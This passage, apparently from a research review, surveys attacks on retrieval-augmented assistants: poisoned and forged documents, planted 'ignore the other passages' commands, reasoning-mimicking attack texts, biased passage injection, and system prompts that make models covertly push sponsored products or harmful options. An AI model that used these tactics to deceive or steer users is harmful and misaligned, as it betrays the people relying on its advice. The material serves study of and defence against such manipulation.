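| Imitation, same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
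| Liar | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

All six models did best with helpful pages and worst, or nearly worst, with Liar documents. Amirshahi and colleagues think the Liar documents were effective because their wording didn't have to follow an existing page. They also suggest the models resisted COVID-19 misinformation better because developers had concentrated on it in training, but they didn't test this.

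**The wording of the question.** Each question had a neutral version, one that leaned towards the truth and one that leaned away from it. For a treatment that works, the version leaning towards the truth mentioned that a doctor had said it works and asked for more information. The version leaning away expressed disbelief and asked the model to agree.

Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general-health questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the truth and 66.7% when it leaned away. A helpful page nearly removed this gap by raising the lower figure to 93.0%. A harmful page lowered the figures to 50.9% and 32.6%. With a Liar document, accuracy was below 5% whatever the wording. Amirshahi and colleagues describe the same ordering across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. With harmful COVID-19 pages, for instance, GPT-5 did slightly better on neutral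 questions than on those leaning towards the truth.

Adding one helpful document recovered less than half of the accuracy that GPT-4.1 lost to a Liar document on general-health questions leaning towards the truth. The model was right 92.5% of the time with no documents and 1.7% of the time with a Liar document alone. With a helpful document added, it was right 39.1% of the time when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. These results for pairs of documents support a weaker claim than the paper's abstract, which says that robustness can be preserved when helpful evidence is also present.

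Accuracy recovered better on COVID-19. For imitations of harmful pages on the same question, a helpful document raised accuracy from about 55% to between 68.3% and 76.7%. The paper's text reports this result for neutral questions, but the starting figure matches the table's entry for questions leaning towards the truth.

Accuracy came close to 100% only when helpful evidence dominated. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 usually answered every question correctly. With eight Liar passages and two helpful ones, it got 4.35% of the general-health questions right, even when the wording leaned towards the truth. The larger group always came first, which could have affected these results, but order made little difference in the tests with pairs.

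The researchers also let a ranking model choose the ten passages. On average, more than nine were adversarial, and accuracy on neutral general-health questions fell to 13.0%. But the collection had an unusually high share of adversarial documents even before ranking: six for every helpful one, and more than three quarters of the total.

### Which cues sway a model

When two documents disagree, a careful reader would ask who wrote them and how they know. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the named source influences a model's choice. They used fictional people, products and organisations from an existing dataset, NeoQA, so the 13 open-weight models they tested had no relevant knowledge to draw on. Each model read two tables that differed in a single fact and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers compared the probability it gave to version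 A with and without named sources:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives a reliability score of 9 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when a government agency vouches for the 9 and a social media user for the rival score, the source preference is 12 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

**Apparent authority.** Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall. All 13 gave more weight to a fact with a named source than to one without. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. AuthChain, the single-text attack described earlier, exploits authority by adding a named institution to its planted text. Anyone can falsely attribute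 a text to an agency, and these tests did not require the models to check the attribution.

**Claimed consensus and repetition.** Schuster and colleagues set one government source against two social media users who agreed with each other. When a single table named both users as its sources, the models' preference shifted towards the users by only 6 points on average, and the models still favoured the government. When the same table appeared twice, once under each user's name, the shift was 34 points and every model favoured the users. The shift was still 30 points when both copies carried the same user's name, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it.

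These experiments used multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so a model that writes out its reasoning might behave differently. Giving the models the option to say that the question couldn't be answered changed little. That response was arguably right when neither table had a source, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

**Stated authorship.** In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Abolghasemi (2026) tested the effect of labelling each document as written by a human or by a language model. Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from MS-MARCO, citing their sources. Each question came with ten documents by default, only one of which contained the answer. Abolghasemi then swapped the labels without changing the documents.

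All three models cited the relevant document more accurately when it carried the human label and the others carried the machine label. The advantage ranged from about 3 to 18 percentage points across models, datasets and measures, and it persisted when a machine had written the text. The labels had less effect on the answers. In one comparison, GPT-4's rate of correct answers was 77.6% with the favourable labels and 75.8% with the labels swapped. In another, it was slightly lower with the favourable labels. The study shows that a label can change which source a model cites, but it included no deliberately false documents, so it doesn't show that a label can make a model accept a false claim.

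**CorruptRAG plants text that calls the accepted answer outdated**, which gives the model a reason to disregard both its own knowledge and any honest passage. A model should accept such a claim when it is true, since replacing old facts is one purpose of retrieval. But the results in *Stale-Document Poisoning* suggest that models are poor at telling which of two facts is newer. GPT-5.5 usually replaced the current answer with an outdated one.

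AuthChain relies on a chain of supporting reasons as well as on authority. The AdversarialCoT attack goes further by making the document resemble the model's own step-by-step reasoning, so it is a useful test of whether reasoning protects a model.

### Do stronger or reasoning models judge better?

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a counterpart trained to reason. Reasoning helped more against a crude command than against misleading evidence. A planted command to ignore the other passages succeeded 65% of the time against the standard model and 32% against the reasoning model. A single PoisonedRAG text, which presents misleading evidence, succeeded 58% and 51% of the time, respectively.

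The reasoning model resisted the document written to resemble reasoning no better than the standard model did. The document succeeded 74% of the time against the reasoning model and 72% against the standard one. The attacker had revised this document after seeing the model's responses, while the rival attacks were not revised this way. But an unrevised version also did slightly better against the reasoning model, succeeding 56% of the time compared with 53% against the standard model.

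One revised document succeeded on 52% to 80% of questions against three larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. The range was 54% to 83% among cases in which the retriever picked the document. The attacker must be able to question the target system repeatedly and see its reasoning. A document tuned against one model usually worked less well on another.

General capability seems to offer little protection either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found no systematic advantage for larger models. In the health study, GPT-5 resisted adversarial COVID-19 documents better than GPT-4.1, but the two did about equally badly against the strongest adversarial documents on general health. *When Context Misleads: In-context Learning with Jurisdiction* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 base models tended to be worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading context, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only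 13.56% on the paper's benchmark. The misleading material there acted mainly through worked examples in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to retrieved documents.

*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reviews earlier research that offers a possible explanation. That research found that models trained to reason are still vulnerable to false premises, and it traced the vulnerability to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. If that is right, a model that reasons more will often still reason from the false premise.

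### The cost of distrust

A model that always defers to retrieved documents will repeat whatever an attacker plants in them. Making it rely on them less would reduce this risk, but a model that ignores them entirely can't use any new information they contain.

The health study's figures give a rough idea of when deference pays. GPT-5 answered 81.6% of neutral general-health questions correctly on its own, 98.7% with a helpful page and 2.6% with a Liar document. Let h be the share of retrieved documents that are helpful, and suppose the rest are Liar documents. Reading one document gives the same accuracy as reading none when:

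98.7h + 2.6(1 − h) = 81.6

This gives h = 0.82, so retrieval improves GPT-5's accuracy on these questions only if more than about 82% of the documents it reads are helpful. With ordinary harmful pages instead of Liar documents, the threshold is about 69%.

The less the model knows, the lower the threshold for a false document to win. If the model knows nothing about a new generator, almost any honest document will improve its knowledge, so it is sensible to defer to the documents. But deferring also leaves the model exposed to a forged report about that generator.

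Testing only for resistance can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model that distrusts everything looks the same as one with good judgement unless the test includes information worth trusting. *Intent-Guided Decoding* found a trade-off in some existing fixes, where some variants recovered more correct answers from misleading context but were substantially less accurate when the context was sound.

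The trade-off may be less severe when a defense targets one specific weakness, such as being swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a passage was repeated, and also prompted it to consider credibility. Together, these cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. The model loses nothing by ignoring repetition, because repeating a passage adds no evidence. A single forged test report is harder to defend against, because a buyer's assistant that learned to ignore unfamiliar test reports would also ignore real ones.

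## How can true evidence be reframed to favour one choice?

A dealer who would rather sell generator B than A can have his AI assistant make true facts seem to favour B, without forging a test report on A. The assistant can do this in four ways: selection (which facts the buyer sees), order (which she reads first), emphasis (how much space and force each fact gets) and interpretation (what the assistant says a fact means for her decision).

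### Four operations on the same facts

Suppose the assistant has retrieved three true facts, invented here to fit the scores in the earlier example:

- In a 1,000-hour endurance test, A stopped once and B stopped four times.
- A burns 1.5 litres of fuel an hour and B burns 1.2.
- Both machines have a two-year warranty.

For a buyer who cares most about reliability, these facts favour A. Each answer in the table makes B look better.

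| Operation | What the assistant does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Leaves out the endurance test | B burns 20% less fuel than A, and both have a two-year warranty. |
| Order | Starts with fuel and ends with the test | B burns 1.2 litres an hour and A burns 1.5. Both have a two-year warranty. In a 1,000-hour test, A stopped once and B four times. |
| Emphasis | Dwells on fuel and mentions the test briefly | Over 1,000 hours, B saves 300 litres of fuel, enough to run it for another 250 hours. Both have a two-year warranty. A stopped once in testing, B four times. |
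| Interpretation | Gives a reason to discount the test | B ran for about 250 hours per stop, so both machines are reliable enough for a home, and B burns less fuel. |

Every answer has to leave something out and put some fact first, so none of these operations is dishonest in itself. They become manipulation when someone uses them to serve an interest other than the reader's. The interpretation in the last row might be good advice for a buyer who loses power twice a year, but it would be bad advice for one who runs medical equipment.

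Fact-checking misses all four because it compares individual claims with a record. If the assistant leaves out the endurance test, every sentence in the answer can still be true, and a checker could notice the omission only by knowing what else the assistant had retrieved. Order and emphasis can't be checked one claim at a time because they are features of the whole answer. "Reliable enough" is a judgement that no record can confirm or refute.

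Wu and Saxena's attack plants accurate but one-sided passages. They ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, on these and on honest passages. In both groups, it lacked the information to judge about 70% of the sentences. Of the claims it could judge, it supported 73% to 79% in the planted passages and 63% in the honest ones, so a filter based on its verdicts would have tended to remove honest passages first. But because it rejected more than a third of the claims it could judge in honest passages, its support is weak evidence that the planted ones were accurate.

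### Ten studies, five of them missing

Selection can reverse a conclusion, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose ten equally strong, independent studies compare A and B, and each one doubles the odds for the option it favours. A reader with no initial preference starts at even odds. Six studies favour A and four favour B, so the full evidence gives:

odds for A = 2⁶ / 2⁴ = 4, or 4 to 1 for A

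Now suppose the assistant shows only one of the six studies for A, together with all four for B:

odds for A = 2¹ / 2⁴ = 1/8, or 8 to 1 for B

A reader who doesn't suspect that studies were hidden would put the probability that A is better at 11%, when the full evidence supports 80%. She would reach that figure without making any mistake in weighing what she read. Hiding only two studies would have brought her to even odds, and hiding a third would have been enough to make her favour B.

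If she knew that ten studies existed and that the assistant withheld only studies favouring A, she could work out that the five missing ones all favour A, which would bring her back to 4 to 1. But an ordinary reader rarely knows how many studies there are, and including one study that favours A may make the answer look balanced.

Order and emphasis sway people who stop reading early or pay uneven attention, but not this ideal reader, because she reaches the same odds whichever study she reads first. In the user study in *LLM Whisperer*, people were much more likely to notice a brand when it appeared early in a chatbot's response.

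An assistant can sway a reader by how it interprets the studies, even if she sees all ten. If it persuades her that three of the studies favouring A were too short to count, she is left with three for A and four for B, and reaches odds of 2 to 1 for B.

### Two theories of persuasion

Economists have one theory of persuading people by choosing what information they get, and another of persuading them by interpreting that information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) covers the first, using the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

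Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30. Each of these 60 is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge is assumed to convict when the odds are even. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows he designed the investigation to get more convictions.

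She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation leads to twice as many convictions as a perfect one would, but her decisions are no more accurate than they were with no information.

The judge still has some protection because she knows the design and sees every result, so her beliefs are correct on average. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the other 40%, which averages to the true rate of 30%. The reader of the ten studies lacks this protection because she doesn't know how the studies were chosen, and the assistant can withhold results after seeing them. Selection can therefore leave her worse off than if she had read nothing.

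Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who offers an interpretation of data that the other person can already see. In their example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose last three succeeded. The investor starts out treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under that assumption, the expected chance of success next time is:

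(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

In the example, the same success rate applies to all five startups, so the correct forecast is 4/7, or 57%. But the persuader claims that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. The forecast then becomes 4/5, or 80%.

The false story also fits the past results better. This exact sequence would occur 1.7% of the time if a single unknown success rate applied throughout, compared with 8.3% if a new unknown rate applied after the second startup. An investor who chose the story with the better fit would therefore choose the false one. It fits well because the persuader saw the results before deciding where to place the break.

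The theory depends on some strong assumptions about the investor. She doesn't think of new stories herself, distrust a story because of who tells it, or allow for the persuader's freedom to tailor it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also considered more sceptical investors and found that the main results broadly held. Even so, a persuader can't make people believe just anything, because a story that fits the data closely makes the data unsurprising and so gives people less reason to change their minds.

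*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory on people. Investors saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. Advisors sent them an account of when the change happened and how likely the company was to succeed before and after it. Some advisors earned more if investors were too optimistic, some if investors were too pessimistic, and some if investors were accurate. The investors didn't know which kind of advisor they had.

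Investors with a biased advisor ended up further from the truth, even when the advisor knew nothing they didn't. In one part of the experiment, each investor had to choose between an advisor's story and the process that had really produced the data, and they chose the story 49% of the time. Three changes to the set-up that might have protected investors did not bring the average investor closer to the truth.

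This was a stylised task with one kind of data, so the 49% is weak evidence of how often an AI assistant would succeed. But the result suggests that showing people the evidence won't reliably protect them from a bad reading of it. A buyer who opens every page her assistant cites may still judge those pages by the assistant's account of what matters.

A slanted interpretation can also be partly helpful. *Online Appendix* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam) splits the effect of persuasion into an information component and a framing component. The first is what the receiver would gain by replacing her own interpretation of the data with the true one. The second is the further change when she adopts the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. A buyer who can't interpret an endurance test might therefore do better with a slanted assistant than with none, but worse than with an honest one.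 An experiment that compares a slanted assistant only with no assistant could miss this harm.

### Reframing through the corpus

An outsider who adds enough one-sided passages to a corpus can push the honest ones out of the top-k results. This has the same effect on the answer as deleting the honest passages, which an outsider usually can't do. Wu and Saxena call this attack Epistemic Bias Injection.

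To study it, Wu and Saxena use a number to represent which side a passage takes. They start with several anchor passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints, and an encoder turns each one into an embedding. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which the embeddings differ most, which they call the polarization axis. If the anchors differ mainly in viewpoint, the axis runs from one side of the argument to the other.

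The polarization score is a passage's position along the axis:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Here u is an arrow of length 1 that points along the axis, and E(d) is the passage's embedding. In two dimensions, with the axis at (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0, and one at (−3, −4) scores −5. The signs only distinguish the two sides and don't imply that either is better. The bias of a passage is the distance between its score and that of a reference passage, such as one that people have labelled neutral:

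bias = |PS(d) − PS(d_ref)|

Wu and Saxena checked the score against GPT-5.2, which rated passages from 50 questions on social, cultural and technological subjects on a seven-point scale from opposing to supporting. The average rank correlation was 0.896, where 1 would mean that both methods put the passages in the same order. The test measured agreement between two automated methods and included no human raters.

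A planted passage needs three properties:

- **Relevance.** It is more similar to the question than the honest passages are, so the retriever ranks it above them.
- **Bias.** Its polarization score lies beyond those of all the honest passages, on the side the attacker wants.
- **Stealth.** It is accurate, reads naturally and contains no commands, so ordinary checks for falsehoods or suspicious text don't single it out.

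Between 75% and 78% of the passages Wu and Saxena generated had both of the first two properties. Their attacker knew the target question but had no access to the retriever, the honest passages or the model that wrote the answer.

They tested the attack on 452 open-ended questions with a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, the model received five passages and an instruction to think critically. The table shows attacks in the negative direction first, then the positive. Each shift is a percentage of how far from zero the model's answers were, on average, before the attack.

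| Passages planted | Planted share of the five passages read | Shift in answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Shift in answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19%, 20% | 67%, 92% | 40%, 36% |
| 5 | 93%, 92% | 125%, 203% | 115%, 185% |
| 10 | 98%, 97% | 132%, 203% | 122%, 201% |

When one passage was planted, the retriever almost always picked it, filling one of the five places. Five planted passages took nearly all the places, so planting ten made little further difference. The choices of GPT-4.1, by far the largest model tested, shifted less than those of the other models after one planted passage but about as much after five.

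The percentages are relative to the answers' average distance from zero before the attack, so a larger percentage can mean a smaller shift on the polarization scale. The DeepSeek model's answers started 0.060 from zero, so a shift of 203% is about 0.12. On HotpotQA, with its questions rewritten to be open-ended, five negative passages produced a shift of 454%, but the answers started only 0.013 from zero, so the shift was about 0.059. On the Wikipedia questions, the same attack produced a shift of 125%, or about 0.075. Comparing the absolute shifts is also rough, because each question has its own axis.

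The models seem to have reduced the slant slightly, but most of it still reached their answers, despite the instruction to think critically. With five planted passages, the average score of the retrieved passages moved by 0.11 to 0.16, while the DeepSeek model's answers moved by 0.08 to 0.12.

**One axis can't capture every disagreement.** Wu and Saxena chose the direction that separates their anchor passages most strongly, and they acknowledge that real debates can involve several independent questions. A buyer comparing generators has to consider at least reliability, running cost and quietness. An answer could play down reliability and still sit in the middle of an axis that runs from quiet to cheap. The anchors might also differ most in style, for instance if half were technical and half conversational.

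The middle of the axis isn't necessarily the truth either, since a good answer to a settled question should take a side. Wu and Saxena measure how far the attack moves an answer from where it would otherwise have been, so they don't have to decide what a fair answer looks like. But this doesn't show whether the original answer was any good. They also say it is unclear how large a shift has to be before it changes what a reader believes. They still put the score to practical use in building a filter, BiasDef.

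### Reframing through instructions

A planted passage affects only the questions that retrieve it, but the system prompt accompanies every question. Without changing the corpus or the retriever, an operator can therefore slant every comparison the assistant makes by adding one sentence that asks it to lead with running costs.

The cited sources are therefore genuine. A buyer who follows the links will find the same fuel figures the assistant gave, which may increase her trust in the answer. To discover the slant, she would have to read the retrieved pages that the assistant didn't cite, or ask the same question of an assistant with neutral instructions.

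The operator writes the prompt before knowing what anyone will ask or what the retriever will find. Aina studies a similar problem in economics, in which a persuader supplies interpretations without knowing what the other person will observe. The operator has an advantage over that persuader because the model reads the retrieved passages before answering and can fit a general instruction to the particular facts.

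In the 2024 study *LLM Whisperer*, the supplier of a ready-made prompt replaces a few words with synonyms so that the model mentions a chosen brand more often. This mainly affects selection, because the reader may never consider a brand that the model doesn't mention.

The researchers tested four small open models (Llama 2, two versions of Llama 3, and Gemma) and collected 1,000 responses to each prompt. Synonyms increased how often a model mentioned the target by up to 78 percentage points, but the average increase for brands was only 0.7 to 1.1 points, even after excluding brands that a model never mentioned or already mentioned more than half the time. Synonyms therefore usually have almost no effect, but the few large effects are still a concern because an attacker can test many versions and distribute only the best one.

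The researchers then showed 845 people a prompt and a response and asked which brand they would pick. In four of six product categories, significantly more people picked the target brand when the prompt had been altered, by 11 to 32 points. In the other two, the increases weren't statistically significant. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the altered prompts. The researchers chose the six pairs of prompts partly for having the largest effects on the models, so the results don't represent a typical altered prompt. Participants also didn't spend any money, and all the models are now old.

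*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct instruction to argue one side with a milder influence, the user's own stated opinion. Its 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity and the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated an opinion and ended with a yes-or-no question. The explicit version also asked the model to focus on evidence either for or against that opinion, while the implicit version did not.

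A model that ignored the instructions would still appear to follow them half the time. For example, if the user believes that gravity makes objects fall, a model that always agrees because the belief is true would follow the instruction to support it and disobey the instruction to challenge it. Only a compliance rate above 50% therefore suggests that the prompt influenced the answers.

| Model | Followed an explicit instruction | Agreed with the user's stated opinion |
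|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

Every model followed explicit instructions significantly more than half the time. Stated opinions had a much weaker effect. In the paper's table, only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the user's stated opinion significantly more than half the time, though the paper's discussion names Claude instead of Qwen. The table may understate the effect for Gemini, which declined to take a side in 7.6% of its answers to these opinion prompts and agreed with the user in 54% of the rest.

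Explicit instructions also worked on factual topics, with rates of 63% for biology, 68% for physics and 75% for mathematics. Raising the models' reasoning effort from medium to high made no systematic difference.

The explanations show how a model can support the wrong side of a factual question with true statements. When asked about the angles of a triangle, some models cited spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. This interpretation is mathematically correct, but it misleads someone asking about ordinary triangles. On opinion topics, models tended to select arguments for the side they had taken and leave out the rest, which also didn't require inventing anything.

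The experiment had no retrieved documents, and the user gave the instructions herself, so she knew she had asked for one side. Someone reading an answer slanted by a system prompt doesn't know that one side was requested. The study also required a yes or no, so some models may have treated the question as a request to argue the assigned case. The results are therefore better evidence that models follow slanting instructions than that readers would be misled. Still, the gap between the two columns suggests that an operator's direct instruction could have far more influence than the buyer's hint about which generator she prefers.

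### The generator buyer, misled twice

The buyer weighs reliability at 0.5, running cost at 0.3 and quietness at 0.2, which puts A ahead of B by 7.3 to 6.6. Suppose the assistant's answer dwells on fuel prices until she treats running cost as equally important as reliability. Her weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The scores haven't changed, so the totals are:

A: 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.0

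B: 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8

She still buys A. If she had learned that she would be running the generator every day, the new weights might even be right.

Adding the forged test report lowers A's reliability from 9 to 8. With the new weights, A's total falls to 6.6 and she buys B. The table shows all four cases.

| | True reliability score for A (9) | Forged score (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Her own weights | A wins, 7.3 to 6.6 | A wins, 6.8 to 6.6 |
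| Weights after reframing | A wins, 7.0 to 6.8 | B wins, 6.8 to 6.6 |

Neither the forged report nor the reframing changes her purchase by itself, but together they do, even though neither makes the other stronger. Each alone cuts A's lead by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2. Together they cut it by 0.9, less than the 1.0 expected if their effects simply added up, because a buyer who cares less about reliability is also less affected by a lie about it.

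The purchase changes because the combined loss is larger than A's original lead of 0.7. Researchers who recorded only what she bought would see no effect from either manipulation alone but a reversal from the two together. They could wrongly conclude that the manipulations amplified each other, when their separate effects had simply added up to enough to cross the threshold. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need to measure how strongly she preferred A, or test many buyers whose preferences start at different distances from the threshold.

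## How strongly do steered assistants change what people choose, and do people notice?

The generator buyer's case shows how reframing can change what someone buys, but not how often it would. Measuring that requires many people with different starting preferences, some using an assistant with slanted instructions and others using the same assistant without them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two such experiments on book choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data.

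### The bookshop experiment

The 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. They browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, and each chose one to receive. About a fifth used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

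Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it retrieved the five books whose embeddings were closest to its query. Software then picked one of the five at random and marked it as sponsored, so sponsored books suited the shoppers as well as the others did, on average. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of shoppers would choose a sponsored book.

There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement.** The search page showed sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
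- **Chat placement.** The assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The display was the same, but the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The model had the same aim, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

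| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in people keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Wording changed choices far more than placement did. Switching from the search page to a chat that listed sponsored books first raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Telling the model to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. Without that instruction, 73.2% of chat users picked an unsponsored book. If the instruction never put anyone off a sponsored book, it changed the choice of about 47% of the people who would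 otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. The five models didn't differ significantly.

Of the four ways to reframe evidence, order alone did little here. That may be because the assistant showed only five books at a time, so nobody had to scroll far to see the last one. Order could matter more in a long written answer.

### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in the chat transcripts and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The models were also more likely to tailor a sponsored book's description to the shopper's tastes (by 65 points), embellish the description (43 points) and mention that other readers liked the book (33 points).

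The assistants gave caveats and warnings 55 points more often for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Sponsored books received 67 more words on average. Outright false claims were rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to in most conversations.

Making the other books less appealing seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored one. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model hedged about the other books, followed by when it described them flatly, and then by when it used tailoring. Praise showed no link with the outcome, but the models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so there were very few conversations without praise to compare.

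These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation. A shopper who was already wavering may have prompted more hedging and also been easier to persuade. But if the pattern is causal, watching for a sales pitch would give shoppers little protection. Someone buying a generator might notice an assistant's lavish praise for B but miss that it gave A only one lukewarm sentence.

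### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. In the persuasion version, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%

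So people who suspected the assistant usually knew what it was promoting, but more than three quarters suspected nothing. Some people would have suspected bias even without persuasion. For the two placement versions, reversing the same calculation implies that 10% to 12% of people reported bias, and the books they named were sponsored only 24% to 38% of the time. Persuasion therefore raised the share who reported bias by only 10 to 13 percentage points.

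**Concealment made the assistant less persuasive and harder to detect.** Open persuasion had increased sponsored choices over chat placement, and concealment shrank that increase by about 60%. It also cut detection accuracy by about half, because the models toned down the tactics that had given them away. Sponsored books received only 29 extra words, and perfunctory descriptions of the other books were 8 percentage points more common instead of 42. Concealed persuasion still produced about 14 percentage points more sponsored choices than chat placement, so an operator who fears exposure could accept a smaller effect for a lower chance of being caught.

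**Labels helped less than Salvi and colleagues had predicted.** With a warning and a label on every promoted book, 55.5% of people still chose one. The reduction of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The comparison is also less well controlled than the others because the labelled and concealed versions ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the rest. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

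The detection score of 35.1% seems surprisingly low, given that the sponsored books were labeled. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the assistant's advice. Some may also have felt that openly declared promotion isn't bias. If so, the score understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

### Did people regret their choices?

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the swap again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

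Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, since people stood by steered choices as often as by others. Weak preferences could also explain this, because they would make a choice easy to influence and give people little to regret afterwards. More than 60% of people in every version preferred a dollar to their book, even though every book in the catalogue cost at least $2.99 and the average price was $7.40, so most people can't have wanted their book very much. Among those who did, the response was stronger than it first appears, because a fall of 5 points from about 35% means that roughly one in seven of them gave up their book.

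The experiment's main limit is that choosing a book has no correct answer. The five books the assistant retrieved were all close to the shopper's request, and the sponsored one was chosen from them at random. A shopper steered to that book may enjoy it as much as the one she would otherwise have picked. People who used the chat versions were no less confident that their book suited them. The experiment shows that instructions to a model can redirect choices on a large scale, but not that the redirected choices were worse.

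The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books outside the shop. A real shopper can read reviews, and has more reason to when buying a generator than when buying a book. But a real advertiser could promote whichever product best suits each shopper, which Salvi and colleagues expect to work better than promoting one at random.

### When one option is clearly best

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one best option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were products that didn't exist, exceeded the person's needs or would make the person dependent on them. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent.

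One agent tried to help, another had a hidden objective to push a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Shift after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
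| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the agents, 35.8% for the neutral one and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden objective. Depending on which figures are right, the hidden objective increased harmful shifts in financial decisions by 26 to 33 percentage points. In emotional decisions, it increased them by about 30 points. Effects of this size are consistent with the bookshop results, though here the shifts were harmful.

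More than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option even after a conversation with the neutral agent, which was meant to help. Without that comparison group, the harm from manipulation would have looked almost twice as large.

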